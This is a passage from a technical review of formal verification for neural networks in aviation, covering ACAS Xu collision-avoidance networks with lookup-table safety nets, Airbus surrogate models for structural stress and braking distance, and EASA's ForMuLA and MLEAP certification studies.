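This rule is correct for rounding to the nearest whole number, which never moves a value by more than 0.5. But the 2024 version of the paper also gives a second form, in which the centre of the zonotope is 0.5 higher, and the two can't both be right. If x ranges over [0.4, 1.8], rounding to nearest gives 0, 1 or 2. The first form gives [−0.1, 2.3], which contains all three values, while the second gives [0.4, 2.8], which leaves out 0.

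The paper also describes the rule as an approximation of the floor function, which always rounds down. Approximating floor would require shifting the centre down by 0.5, which neither form does. For x in [0.9, 1.8], the floor function can return 0, but the first form gives [0.4, 2.3], which excludes 0.

This may just be a misprint. PyRAT is closed-source, so outsiders can't see which rule it uses, but anyone with a licence could test it on a network with a single Cast. An assessor would want that test, because an error of half a step at each conversion is far larger than the floating-point errors discussed in the rest of this section.

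Each conversion adds a noise symbol whenever its input range crosses a rounding threshold, so a quantised network can produce many more symbols than the original. The extra symbols slow PyRAT down and loosen its bounds, but the proof covers a network much closer to the one that runs in the product.

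## Replacing collision-avoidance tables with a verified network

About once a second, ACAS Xu gives a drone one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action has a cost and an outcome that depends partly on chance. They computed the expected cost of every advisory in advance for a large grid of encounters and stored the results in a table. In flight, the software finds the grid point nearest to the current encounter, looks up the five costs and gives the advisory with the lowest one.

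The tables are large because an encounter takes many numbers to describe. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) lists 41 distances to the intruder, 39 directions to it, 39 headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. That makes 89,799,840 states, and each of the five possible previous advisories has its own table. At two bytes per cost, the tables take about 4.5 GB. The latest variants of one GE Aerospace flight management computer have 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

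Researchers at Stanford proposed replacing the tables with 45 small networks. Each network handles one previous advisory and one part of the range of τ, which leaves five inputs. Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, a set of slides on certifying machine learning, says this reduces storage from 4 GB to 3 MB. The 3 MB figure is about right, since each network has 13,305 weights and biases, and the 45 networks together take 2.4 MB at four bytes per number.

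However, a network only approximates its table, and its errors tend to occur where they matter most. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with their tables. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 percent of states where the advisory was clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70 percent of states where it was a turn. An overall accuracy figure obscures this difference if most states need no action. For example, if 90 percent of a table's states were clear of conflict, a network that was right in 98 percent of those states and 60 percent of the rest would still be 94 percent accurate overall.

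### Keeping the table where the network may be wrong

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues (2021) kept part of the table as a backup. Their hybrid controller combines the networks with a safety net and a check module. The safety net holds the table's entries for regions where the networks may be wrong. The check module determines which region the current encounter falls in and uses either the network or the safety net.

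To find those regions, the team cut the input space into boxes whose edges lie on the table's grid values, so every corner of a box is a table entry. Any advisory that the table gives at a corner counts as acceptable throughout the box. Lemesle and colleagues write the resulting property as

N(x) ⊆ LUT(x).

Here x is a whole box, N(x) is the set of advisories the network can give anywhere in it, and LUT(x), short for lookup table, is the set of acceptable advisories. The check module uses the network only in boxes where a verifier has proved this property.

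Here is one box, with invented numbers. The distance lies between 4,000 and 4,200 feet and the intruder's direction between 0.10 and 0.15 radians. The other inputs stay fixed, so the box has four corners. The table gives weak left at three corners and strong left at the fourth, so LUT(x) = {weak left, strong left}. The verifier finds these bounds on the network's costs:

| Advisory | Lowest cost | Highest cost | Can the network choose it? |
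|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 9.0 | 9.6 | No |
| Weak left | 5.1 | 6.0 | Possibly |
| Weak right | 7.8 | 8.5 | No |
| Strong left | 5.4 | 6.2 | Possibly |
| Strong right | 8.1 | 9.0 | No |

Within the box, the cost of weak left is at most 6.0. The costs of three other advisories are always above 6.0, so the network cannot select them. That leaves weak left and strong left, and the box passes because the table permits both.

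Now suppose the table gives weak left at all four corners. The same bounds are no longer enough, because they don't rule out strong left. A verifier that bounds the difference between the two costs may still prove that the network matches the table. If the cost of strong left is at least 0.2 higher than that of weak left everywhere in the box, the network always selects weak left. If the verifier finds no proof, the box goes into the safety net, even if the network is correct there.

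The design therefore works well even with an incomplete verifier. If the verifier returns "unknown" for a box, the system uses a little more memory and the drone still gets the table's advice. A false proof is much worse, because the drone then relies on the network in that box and nothing will correct the network's errors.

The property is weaker in boxes whose corners have different advisories. In the first version of the example, the network could advise strong left at a corner where the table has weak left, and the box would still pass. In the 87 percent of boxes where the table gives a single advisory, the system's outputs are exactly the same as the table's, as Damour and colleagues claim of the system as a whole. In the others, the proof shows only that the network agrees with one of the surrounding entries.

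### How many boxes passed

Damour and colleagues set τ to zero and the two speeds to 438 and 414 feet per second, which they describe as usually the worst case. That left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. They first ran DeepPoly, a fast incomplete method closely related to DECOMON's, and passed the boxes it couldn't settle to two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet. For each of three sets of networks, DeepPoly took about 15 minutes and the exact solvers another 48 to 63 hours. The boxes that needed the exact solvers were those where ACAS Xu orders a turn.

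It is unclear how many boxes failed because the published safety net sizes conflict. The bounds of each failed box take 24 bytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports safety nets of 162 kB and 39 kB for the two best designs, which correspond to about 6,750 and 1,600 boxes, or 2.2 and 0.5 percent of the total. The 2021 paper's own text gives only about 4 kB for each design, which would be fewer than 200 boxes.

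The 2026 paper also gives a puzzling size of 122 MB for the design with 50 units per layer, since 45 networks of that shape need only 2.4 MB. All these figures are far below 4 GB, so the networks do save memory, but exactly how much is uncertain.

Pagetti later reported results for the same 304,000 boxes and for a version in which both aircraft's speeds vary. The 12 speed values for each aircraft form 11 intervals, so the larger version has 304,000 × 11 × 11 boxes, or about 36.8 million.

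| Networks | Proved, fixed speeds | Time | Proved, varying speeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Reluplex) | 84% | 5 days | no result | over a year |
| "Adversarial" | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| "Corner" | 90% | 32 hours | no result | over a month |
| "Deellip" | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

The labels seem to refer to training methods. "Deellip" is presumably deel-lip, a library for training networks whose outputs cannot change too quickly. With varying speeds, these networks took about a tenth as long as the adversarial ones, and their share of proved boxes was only half a percentage point lower. The slides introduce DECOMON just before these results but don't name the verifier that produced them.

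With varying speeds, even the best networks leave 2.4 million boxes unproved. Storing each box's bounds in the safety net, as the 2021 design did, would take 97 MB, about forty times as much as the networks. Using one bit per box to mark every box as proved or unproved would take less than 5 MB, plus the table entries. The storage format can therefore matter more than the choice of network. These figures cover only one value of τ.

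### How the proof enters the certification argument

Damour and colleagues use the proofs as one piece of evidence in an assurance case, an argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Its 120 elements include claims, evidence, the reasoning that connects them, the backing for that reasoning, and "defeaters", circumstances in which a conclusion might fail.

The proofs support the robustness claim that the developers have identified and mitigated the situations in which the network can't be trusted. Verification identifies these situations as unproved boxes, and the safety net mitigates them. The functional requirements come from the tables, so the team can trace each proof to a requirement. The safety net and the check module are ordinary software, which DO-178C already covers.

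One defeater in the assurance case is that standardised data may not be enough to demonstrate conformity. So in addition to the proofs, the team compared the hybrid controller with the original tables in simulated encounters.

In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of argument into patterns for the future ED-324/ARP6983 standard and applied them to ACAS Xu. The team includes members of the committee writing the standard, but it calls the paper a "free interpretation" of a draft and warns that parts of the argument may have to change. An applicant could use the paper as a template, but not as an accepted means of compliance.

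In 2024 Gabreau, Lemesle and colleagues followed with *A study of an ACAS-Xu exact implementation using ED-324/ARP6983*. This work by Airbus and CEA used PyRAT to analyse int8 versions of the networks.

Int8 arithmetic suits the exact implementation named in the title because its whole-number sums are exact. It also cuts the weights of the 45 networks from 2.4 MB to about 0.6 MB. The int8 networks need their own safety net, because quantisation may change which boxes fail. If PyRAT used an incorrect form of its Cast rule for converting numbers, it could pass a box that belongs in that safety net.

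### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes the tables are correct. RTCA (2021), a US aviation standards body, planned to publish the official performance standard for ACAS Xu as DO-386, jointly with the European ED-275. Damour and colleagues argue that authorities have recognised the tables through this standardisation. That is a reasonable basis for a replacement, since the hybrid only has to be as good as the original. But the hybrid would reproduce any error in the tables and still pass the proofs. The standard's algorithm description, listed in GlobalSpec's catalogue, doesn't discuss how the designers optimised the tables, so an assessor would have to look elsewhere for that.

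The proof also covers only one decision at a time, but avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them. Each turn changes the next set of inputs, and each advisory determines which network the system uses next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed this loop by working backward from unsafe states and found the compressed prototype unsafe. The networks it studied had no safety net, so the result doesn't refute the hybrid design.

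It does show how little the ten well-known ACAS Xu properties establish, because they also concern single decisions. Damour and colleagues add that nobody has explicitly linked those properties to the avoidance standard. The annual verification competition still uses them, in a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe as having 186 instances, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and six on a single network each. A high score on that benchmark is therefore no evidence that a tool can prove containment in the tables.

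In boxes whose corners differ, the hybrid's advice can depart from the table's, and a small difference early in an encounter can lead to a different flight path. The hybrid is therefore not guaranteed to behave as the table does over a whole encounter. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues argue in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* that aircraft cannot use such networks unless they have been exhaustively verified as safe.

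Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, came closer to this for vertical avoidance. They proved safety over unlimited time in some scenarios and found regions with counterexamples in others. However, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, point out that such guarantees apply to networks computed with real numbers and don't account for rounding errors in the code that runs.

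That code is the third thing the proof leaves out. Pagetti describes ACETONE, a generator that turns a trained network into simple C code for critical systems. The code's outputs differ from the training framework's by around one millionth. This difference matters only where the two lowest costs are almost equal, but the developers measured it and did not prove an upper limit.

The developers also have to show that the code always finishes in time. For one ACAS Xu network, a timing analysis gave a worst case of 6.1 million processor cycles for ACETONE's code and 36.8 million for code from another generator, Keras2C. At 100 million cycles per second, ACETONE's worst case is about 0.06 seconds, well within the one second between the system's decisions.

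### Checking every state instead

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* and *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* avoid the need for a verifier by making the set of possible inputs finite. The second paper proposes rounding each input to a grid before it reaches the network, much as the original system does before looking up a table entry. An engineer can then run the network on every possible input. Doing so on the target hardware also checks the compiled code and its rounding errors.

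This is practical for ACAS Xu. The five tables together have 449 million states, and one run of ACETONE's code took about 534,000 cycles on an ARM processor. At a billion cycles per second, a single processor could check every state in less than three days. That is about as long as the fastest verification run with varying speeds, which covered only one value of τ. The box proofs also cover all the encounters between grid points, so checking the grid alone is enough only if the system also rounds its inputs to grid points in flight.

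*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center, checks every grid point for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance. Its best networks have three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 units and reproduce at least 97 percent of the data. A small table stores the states they get wrong. Together, the network and the small table are almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for HCAS and more than 10 times smaller for VCAS.

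The code is public, whereas the 2021 team did not release the details needed to reproduce its results. But HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, and the full standards have state spaces up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in this study, so the savings may not carry over to the full standards.

### Compressing the tables without a network

Boniol and colleagues use no neural network. They store each table as a set of binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions that share any common parts. The order of the questions affects the size of the graph. For example, the rule "y and (x or z)" needs three questions if y comes first. If y is false, the rule is false. If y is true, the next question is about x, and the question about z is needed only if x is false. Starting with x and then y takes four questions, because the question about y appears twice.

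For ACAS Xu, the questions are about the 30 bits that encode a state. Neighbouring grid values have codes that differ in only one bit, so neighbouring states with the same advice can share more of the graph. The graph's size depends heavily on the order of the questions. In the table for a previous advisory of strong right, a better order cut the graph from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. At 16 bytes per node, the smaller graph would take about 8 MB, so five of similar size would take roughly 40 MB.

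The diagrams reproduce the table's advice exactly at every grid point, and checking whether a particular advisory applies takes at most 30 questions. Boniol and colleagues also checked that every state has exactly one advisory. To verify a safety property, they combine the diagram with one that describes the forbidden states and check whether the result is empty. If it isn't, any state left in it is a counterexample. The method doesn't need over-approximation, so it never returns "unknown".

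Part of the saving comes from storing only the chosen advisory rather than the five costs. Three bits are enough to identify one of five advisories, so a plain table for all 449 million states would take about 168 MB. That fits in the 512 MB computer mentioned earlier, with no network, safety net or diagram. A table like this wouldn't work for a system that needs the costs themselves, for example to weigh up advice about several intruders at once.

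### Why ACAS Xu suits verification so well

Frama-C's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the CAISAR platform, says that the system's few inputs and clear meaning have made it a standard benchmark for verification. EASA-funded researchers have also used it. Because the system has only five inputs, a team can cover the whole operational design domain with boxes and combine the local proofs for each box into a proof for the whole domain. The collision-avoidance tables give the acceptable advice for each box. The networks are also small, with 300 hidden units each.

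A network that finds runways in camera images has none of these advantages. The hybrid design is best suited to other large tables, such as those in control or navigation systems, if they have few inputs and the system can use the original entries in regions where the verifier can't reach a conclusion.

But a complete table also makes a network easier to replace, because an engineer can compress the table exactly or check the network at every entry. ACAS Xu is therefore a very good test of a verifier, but weaker evidence that one is needed. A verifier is needed more when a table is too large to enumerate, or when engineers know the correct outputs at only some points and have to rely on general limits elsewhere.

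## Airbus surrogate models for stress and braking distance

Airbus's simulations of structural stress and braking distance take too much memory and computing time to run on board an aircraft. In *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, Ducoffe (2022) says surrogate models are necessary to embed physical models that authorities have already validated.

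That validation covers only the simulation, so the applicant has to justify replacing it with the network. Unlike with ACAS Xu, there is no complete table to check the network against, so engineers rely on more general requirements. For example, a small change in the loads should not change the predicted stress much. The network should never underestimate the braking distance, and the predicted distance should not get shorter when the brakes are in worse condition.

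### Predicting stress from loads

Structural maintenance is often scheduled for the worst case, on the assumption that all aircraft in a fleet have similar flight histories. Scheduling it from each aircraft's own history could avoid unnecessary work, but would require calculating the fatigue from all its flights. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) examines networks that could make this practical.

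Each network predicts 81 stresses from 216 loads. It has two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs each and about 77,000 weights and biases. The team trained five versions for between 2 and 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). All five were research prototypes, less mature than the models Airbus was developing for actual use.

The property is a form of local stability. Starting from a test point x, each load may change independently by up to 5 percent of its own size. Every output Nᵢ must then stay within a tolerance that depends on its original value:

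- ±1 if |Nᵢ(x)| ≤ 10
- ±5 percent of |Nᵢ(x)| if |Nᵢ(x)| > 10

The team calls this the "bow tie", after the shape of the permitted range, with the fixed tolerance as the knot. A point is stable only if all 81 outputs pass. The permitted change drops above 10, where the percentage rule takes over. An output of 10 may move by 1, but an output of 11 may move by only 0.55, and the percentage rule doesn't allow a move of 1 until the output reaches 20. The looser tolerance inside the knot may partly explain why the team found almost no violations there.

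### Attacks first, an exact solver last

Airbus engineers used to check stability by running the network on random inputs around each test point. With 216 inputs, this took a lot of computation and still covered the region only partially. The 2024 study replaced it with a pipeline of three steps:

1. An attack follows the network's gradients for 20 steps and tries to push each output above or below its tolerance. A single success refutes stability for that point.
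2. DECOMON runs CROWN, its default method, on the points that survive. If the bounds on all 81 outputs lie within the tolerances, the point is stable.
3. An in-house verifier takes the remaining points. It writes the network and the violation as a mixed-integer problem, and the commercial solver Gurobi either finds an input that violates the property or shows that none exists.

The team ran the pipeline on 1,000 test points, using a computer with an Apple M2 Pro processor. The team reports detailed results for two of the five networks.

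| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by attacks | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by DECOMON | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
| Left open | 0 | 0 |
| Time for attacks | 10.7 s | 11.5 s |
| Time for DECOMON | 1.96 s | 1.9 s |
| Time for the exact solver | 3.91 s | 307 s |
| Whole pipeline | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Exact solver alone, all 1,000 points | 267 s | 1,091 s |

DECOMON settled 99 percent of the points that reached it for the first network and 96 percent for the second. The exact solver never reached its limit of 300 seconds per point.

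The pipeline was 16 times faster than the exact solver alone for the first network and 3.4 times faster for the second. The pipeline saves time because the solver is slow even on easy points. When the team left out DECOMON for the 500-epoch network, the total time rose from 320 to 580 seconds, so the solver spent about 260 seconds on 529 points that DECOMON settles in less than two seconds. When the team left out the attacks instead, the total time rose to 827 seconds because the solver had to find all 448 counterexamples.

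Attacks and DECOMON remove different points because an attack can only refute stability and DECOMON can only prove it. Their order matters much less. Running DECOMON first would leave only 446 points for the attacks on the 2-epoch network and reduce the total time from 16.6 to roughly 12 seconds. For the 500-epoch network, the total would barely change because the 23 hardest points account for 96 percent of the time.

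The attacks found every violation in both networks, which only the proofs could establish, so the exact solver only confirmed stability. Ducoffe and colleagues expect counterexamples to become harder to find as Airbus makes the networks more stable, so the attacks may start to miss some and leave more work for the solver, which is the slow final step. They plan to speed it up by starting it from CROWN's bounds.

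The paper describes both formal methods as sound, but this holds at best for real arithmetic. Jia and Rinard's attack on MIPVerify broke proofs that also relied on Gurobi.

Airbus has released the pipeline as an open-source library, Airobas. Tutorial slides available from ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, show it in a set of verification tools with DECOMON and XAIrobas. The name XAIrobas suggests a version for explainability.

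### Why almost half the points failed

About 44 percent of the test points were unstable in the 2-epoch network. Longer training didn't help, and the 500-epoch network had six more unstable points. Ordinary training optimizes for accurate predictions at the training points but doesn't directly limit how the output changes around them.

The property may cause some of the failures. Suppose the stress in a part is a − b, where a and b are opposing loads of 100 and 60. The stress is 40, so the property allows it to change by at most 2. If a rises by 5 percent and b falls by 5 percent, the stress becomes 105 − 57 = 48, a change of 8. Even a perfect surrogate would fail here, because the true stress violates the property. With 81 outputs and 216 loads, loads that partly cancel each other are probably common. Real loads also tend to vary together, so some of the combinations that break the property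 may never occur in flight.

Ducoffe and colleagues call the requirement "very permissive", yet they conclude that Airbus should look into looser constraints. Applying the same changes to the simulation would be a useful check. If the simulated stresses also fall outside the bow tie, the requirement needs to change; otherwise, the network needs to change.

Airbus has tried to train more stable networks. Ducoffe describes adding inputs from successful attacks to the training data. The target for such an input can be the stress at the original point, or the network's prediction moved back to the nearest edge of the tolerance. The second choice corrects the network only where it breaks the property, so it affects accuracy less. Most outputs were stable without special training, but about 40 percent remained a problem. Ducoffe's certified training with DECOMON focused on five of these.

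### Overestimation and partial monotonicity

The stress property compares the network's outputs only with each other. For braking distance, the direction of an error also matters, because underestimating the distance could lead a crew to land on a runway that is too short for the aircraft.

Let f be the reference simulation, N the surrogate and D the set of inputs on which engineers want to use it. N overestimates f if

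N(x) ≥ f(x) for every x in D.

Partial monotonicity concerns chosen inputs that have an order, such as the runway being dry or wet. N is monotone in those inputs if, for any x and x′ in D that agree on all the other inputs,

N(x) ≤ N(x′) whenever x′ has the same or a worse condition than x.

Suppose an aircraft that lands at 50 metres per second needs 500 metres on a dry runway and 625 on a wet one. Three surrogates could then behave as follows at that speed:

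| Surrogate | Dry | Wet | Overestimates? | Monotone in runway state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 520 m | 650 m | Yes | Yes |
| B | 660 m | 640 m | Yes | No |
| C | 480 m | 600 m | No | Yes |

B is safe at both points, but an engineer would have good reason to distrust it because it predicts that water shortens the braking distance. C correctly predicts that water lengthens the distance, but it is dangerous. A verifier can prove monotonicity from the network alone, whereas proving overestimation also requires information about f at inputs where nobody has run the simulation.

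### Overestimation without a verifier

*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) gets this information by assuming that the reference function is monotone, meaning that raising any input never lowers the output. The paper then builds a network that must overestimate the function, without using DECOMON or any other verifier.

Take the dry runway, where the distance in the example follows v²/5 for a speed of v metres per second. The simulation gives 320 metres at v = 40 and 500 metres at v = 50. The method requires the network to predict at least 500 metres already at v = 40. If the network is also monotone, then for any speed v between 40 and 50,

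N(v) ≥ N(40) ≥ 500 = f(50) ≥ f(v).

Two simulation runs and one check of the network therefore cover every speed in between, but the prediction at the lower speed is 180 metres too long. Adding a grid point at 45 can reduce the excess at v = 40 to 85 metres. However, a finer grid needs many more points when there are several inputs, so the method subdivides only where the function rises steeply.

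Gauffriau and colleagues make the network monotone by allowing only non-negative weights and using tanh activations, which never decrease. ReLUs would also keep it monotone, but with non-negative weights they can produce only convex functions, which don't fit the many physical quantities that level off. They penalise underestimates more than overestimates during training. They then run the network at every grid point to check that its output is at least the required value, and train a larger network if it falls short anywhere.

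Rounding affects this argument less than it affects most proofs from verifiers. Rounding to nearest never reverses the order of two numbers, and neither does multiplying them by a positive weight or adding the same terms in a fixed order. The deployed network therefore stays monotone if its tanh function is monotone, and the team can recheck the grid points on the target hardware.

The industrial test used a six-input simulation of an unnamed physical phenomenon on an aircraft. In flight, the system compares the result with a threshold before launching an action, and an overestimate makes it launch the action less often. Braking distance appears in the paper only as a possible application in autonomous vehicles.

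| Method | Typical error | Test points overestimated | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Ordinary network trained on values raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Monotone network, regular grid | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Monotone network, adaptive points | 445.7 | not reported | Yes |

The guarantee makes the typical error almost a hundred times larger. Most of the increase comes from the grid rather than the network, since the required values are on average 262.7 above the true ones. The dataset's 150,000 points amount to only about seven values for each of the six inputs. Gauffriau and colleagues call the results acceptable for the application but give no units, so outsiders can't judge what an error of 300 means. The network stores about 17,000 numbers, roughly a tenth as many as the dataset.

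Raising the training values by 300 gives about the same error and no underestimates in the test, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be none elsewhere. In a one-dimensional experiment, raising the values by 0.5 still left 0.5 percent of 100,000 test points too low. The test function jumps at two places, and a fixed margin is least reliable near a jump. As printed, the function also decreases in places between −1 and 1, which violates the paper's own assumption, though a stray minus sign would explain this.

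### Mapping where monotonicity fails

An Airbus research team had already trained a network to estimate braking distance without building monotonicity into it. In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a doctoral thesis prepared with Airbus, Vidot (2022) developed a method to find where such a network violates monotonicity, using a mixed-integer solver rather than DECOMON.

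The network has 15 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 and 29 ReLUs. Ten of the inputs describe the aircraft's four brakes, each of which can be, from best to worst, normal, altered, emergency, burst or released. Since the inputs don't distinguish between two brakes on the same side, the brakes have 225 possible states. The predicted braking distance should increase if at least one brake gets worse and none gets better. This property doesn't apply when one brake is worse and another is better, as when two altered brakes are compared with one normal and one emergency brake.

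Vidot's method finds where a network satisfies the property that worse brakes never give a shorter braking distance. It divides the inputs into cells and, for each cell, places two copies of the network in one mixed-integer problem. Both copies receive the same inputs, except that the brakes are in a worse state in the second. The solver first looks for a case in which the worse brakes give a shorter distance. If there is none, the property holds throughout the cell. If there is one, the solver looks for a case that satisfies the property. If it finds none, the property fails throughout the cell. Otherwise the cell is mixed, and the method splits it into smaller cells for the next round.

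The share of cells in which the property fails throughout is a lower bound on the part of the input space where the network isn't monotone. Adding the mixed cells gives an upper bound. Vidot illustrates this with a simplified braking example:

| Round | Cells in total | Fails throughout | Mixed | Bounds on the failing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0–100% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75–100% |
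| 3 | 16 | 13 | 2 | 81.25–93.75% |

In round 3, the solver need only examine the four parts of the one mixed cell. The bounds can only get tighter from one round to the next, so engineers can stop when the gap is small enough. To exclude ties, the solver counts only violations larger than a small constant, so a proof still allows the distance to fall by less than that constant.

A test on derivatives, which Airbus' JacobiNet library computes, would be too strict for these inputs. A brake has no state between normal and altered, so a network can have the wrong slope between those two states and still put their outputs in the right order.

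The map of failing cells is useful because a system can be certifiable even if its network fails in some cells. Vidot suggests that a conventional function could replace the network in those cells, as the lookup table does in the ACAS Xu hybrid. The percentage of failing cells alone is a weaker measure of safety because it gives every cell the same weight. If 1 percent of cells fail, they could still include the most common landing conditions.

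Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues first published the method in *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (2022). Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues presented it again, with the same case study, in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (2024).

Vidot describes monotonicity as harder to verify than robustness because it concerns the whole domain. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that the two have the same worst-case complexity and that the same solvers apply. These claims are compatible because monotonicity is no harder to check on a given region, but has to be checked over a much larger one. The 2026 result also explains why existing monotonicity checkers either avoid networks with sigmoids or are incomplete.

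### Abstract interpretation on a landing example

Urban, of the French research institute Inria, applied abstract interpretation to the same subject in a tutorial given at Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*. Her example is a toy network, not an Airbus model, with 12 ReLUs and six inputs, including weight, speed and wind. It advises the crew to land or go around, depending on the length of the runway.

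One of her analyses checks whether changing a single input can change the advice. Like a monotonicity check, it compares two runs of the network. In one setting, plain intervals could analyse 76.9 percent of the input space in 8.9 seconds. DeepPoly, the method closest to DECOMON's, analysed all of it in 2.6 seconds. DeepPoly is tighter than plain intervals, and it was faster because it needed fewer cuts. Urban, Lemesle and others developed a rule for choosing which input to cut, which reduced the time to 1.6 seconds.

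Urban also found that cutting a region can make DeepPoly's bounds looser. The bounds on one output were [−1,362, 3,886] over all inputs but [−2,159, 4,480] over a part of them. This can happen because the lower line for a ReLU depends on its input range, and a new line may cancel less well with the others. DECOMON users could see the same effect when they split a box. The bounds for the whole region also hold for each part, so keeping the tighter bound avoids the problem.

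### From 1,000 points to the whole operating domain

The stress study proves stability in boxes around 558 of 1,000 test points for one network and 552 for the other. Those boxes cover almost none of the input space. If each load could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a box would span at most a twentieth of each range, and even all 1,000 boxes together would cover less than 10^−278 of the space. Real flights use only a small part of that space because physics links the loads, but nobody has described that part in a form a verifier could check.

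The proofs can instead support a statistical claim. The test points follow the same distribution as the training data, which Ducoffe and colleagues consider representative of the operating domain. If the points are independent, the 558 stable points out of 1,000 indicate with 95 percent confidence that the 2-epoch network is stable at about 53 to 59 percent of operating points. If all 1,000 had been stable, the unstable share would be below about 0.3 percent, with the same confidence.

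To show that fewer than one point in a million is unstable, Airbus would need to test about three million points and find none unstable. At the speed of the 500-epoch run, the pipeline would take 11 days to check them, or longer if a more stable network sent more points to the exact solver. That is manageable, but it is harder to show that the sample represents future flights, including rare ones with unusual loads.

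With few inputs, engineers can cover the whole domain with boxes, as with ACAS Xu. DECOMON could then help prove that a network overestimates a monotone simulation with six inputs. The simulation's highest value in a box is at the corner where every input is largest. If DECOMON's lower bound on the network is at least that value, the network overestimates everywhere in the box. This doesn't require the network's weights to be positive. A grid like the one Gauffriau and colleagues used has fewer than 150,000 boxes, which would take less than ten minutes at the speed DECOMON reached in the stress study. If the bounds are too loose in a box, engineers could split it, but the smaller boxes may need new simulation runs at their corners.

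## What the EASA studies found about formal verification

The Airbus studies in the last two sections show what a verifier can prove about a network. EASA has supported two studies relevant to the separate question of whether a certification authority would accept such proofs as evidence.

EASA and the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace published the first study, ForMuLA, in April 2023. It covered formal methods, which are mathematical proof techniques such as those used by neural network verifiers. According to EASA, the study identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet the certification objectives in the agency's AI guidance.

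The second study was MLEAP, the project by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. It had a budget of €1.475 million from the EU and ran from May 2022 to May 2024, according to slides from its closing event published by EASA (2024). MLEAP used ForMuLA's results as an input. According to its final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the experiments verified and expanded ForMuLA's findings on formal methods. The experiments show that verifiers can run on quite varied networks, including large ones, but give much less evidence on whether the networks or the tools are good enough.

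### What EASA asks applicants to show

EASA sets out its expectations in a Concept Paper. Issue 2, from March 2024, extended the guidance to applications in which people and AI systems work as a team and the system makes some decisions under human oversight. Four of its objectives concern robustness and stability:

- LM-02: decide how to measure robustness and stability, and what levels are acceptable.
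- LM-11: analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, meaning whether a slightly different training set gives a network that performs about as well.
- LM-12: verify the stability of the trained network.
- LM-13: verify the robustness of the trained network in adverse conditions.

The wording of these objectives doesn't prescribe a method, so a proof is one of several possible ways to meet them. EASA uses "stability" for ordinary inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, while the ISO/IEC 24029 standards call both robustness. The boundary between the two is not always obvious. The MLEAP Consortium lists its proofs about radiation marks on camera images under LM-12 in its final report, but they appear under LM-13 in the slides from EASA's event.

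Another objective, IMP-04, concerns whether the trained network's properties still hold after it is converted for the target hardware. The rounding and quantisation problems described earlier fall under this objective. A previous study by EASA and the company Daedalean recommended treating the converted network as a separate model and repeating every verification step. A team that relies on a verifier would then need new proofs. The Concept Paper does not prescribe an approach.

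The closing slides rate the risk of implementation difficulty as low for LM-12, medium for LM-13 and high for LM-11. A verifier is little help with LM-11 because it analyses the finished network, not the training process. Training still matters to anyone who keeps proofs as evidence, since every retrained network needs new ones. In one experiment, the MLEAP Consortium removed one example per class from a large set of heartbeat recordings and retrained the network. Accuracy on the test data rose or fell by about 10 percent, depending on which examples were removed. Random differences between training runs may explain some of that change, but the consortium doesn't report how much accuracy varies when it retrains on the full set.

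EASA published a rulemaking proposal on AI trustworthiness in 2025 and consulted on a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in 2026. MLEAP organised its experiments around the objectives in EASA's earlier guidance, so an applicant who wants to reuse the experiments has to check each objective against the newer texts.

### Empirical, statistical and formal methods

The MLEAP Consortium sorts methods into three groups. Empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement, statistical methods measure performance on test data, and formal methods provide proofs. The final report compares them as follows.

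| What needs assessing | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained network | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Stability of the converted network | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Bias and variance | Poorly suited | Suitable | Poorly suited |
| Robustness in corner cases | Very specific catastrophic scenarios only | Suitable | Combined with statistics |
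| Relevance | Expert judgement | Not suitable | Combined with empirical methods |
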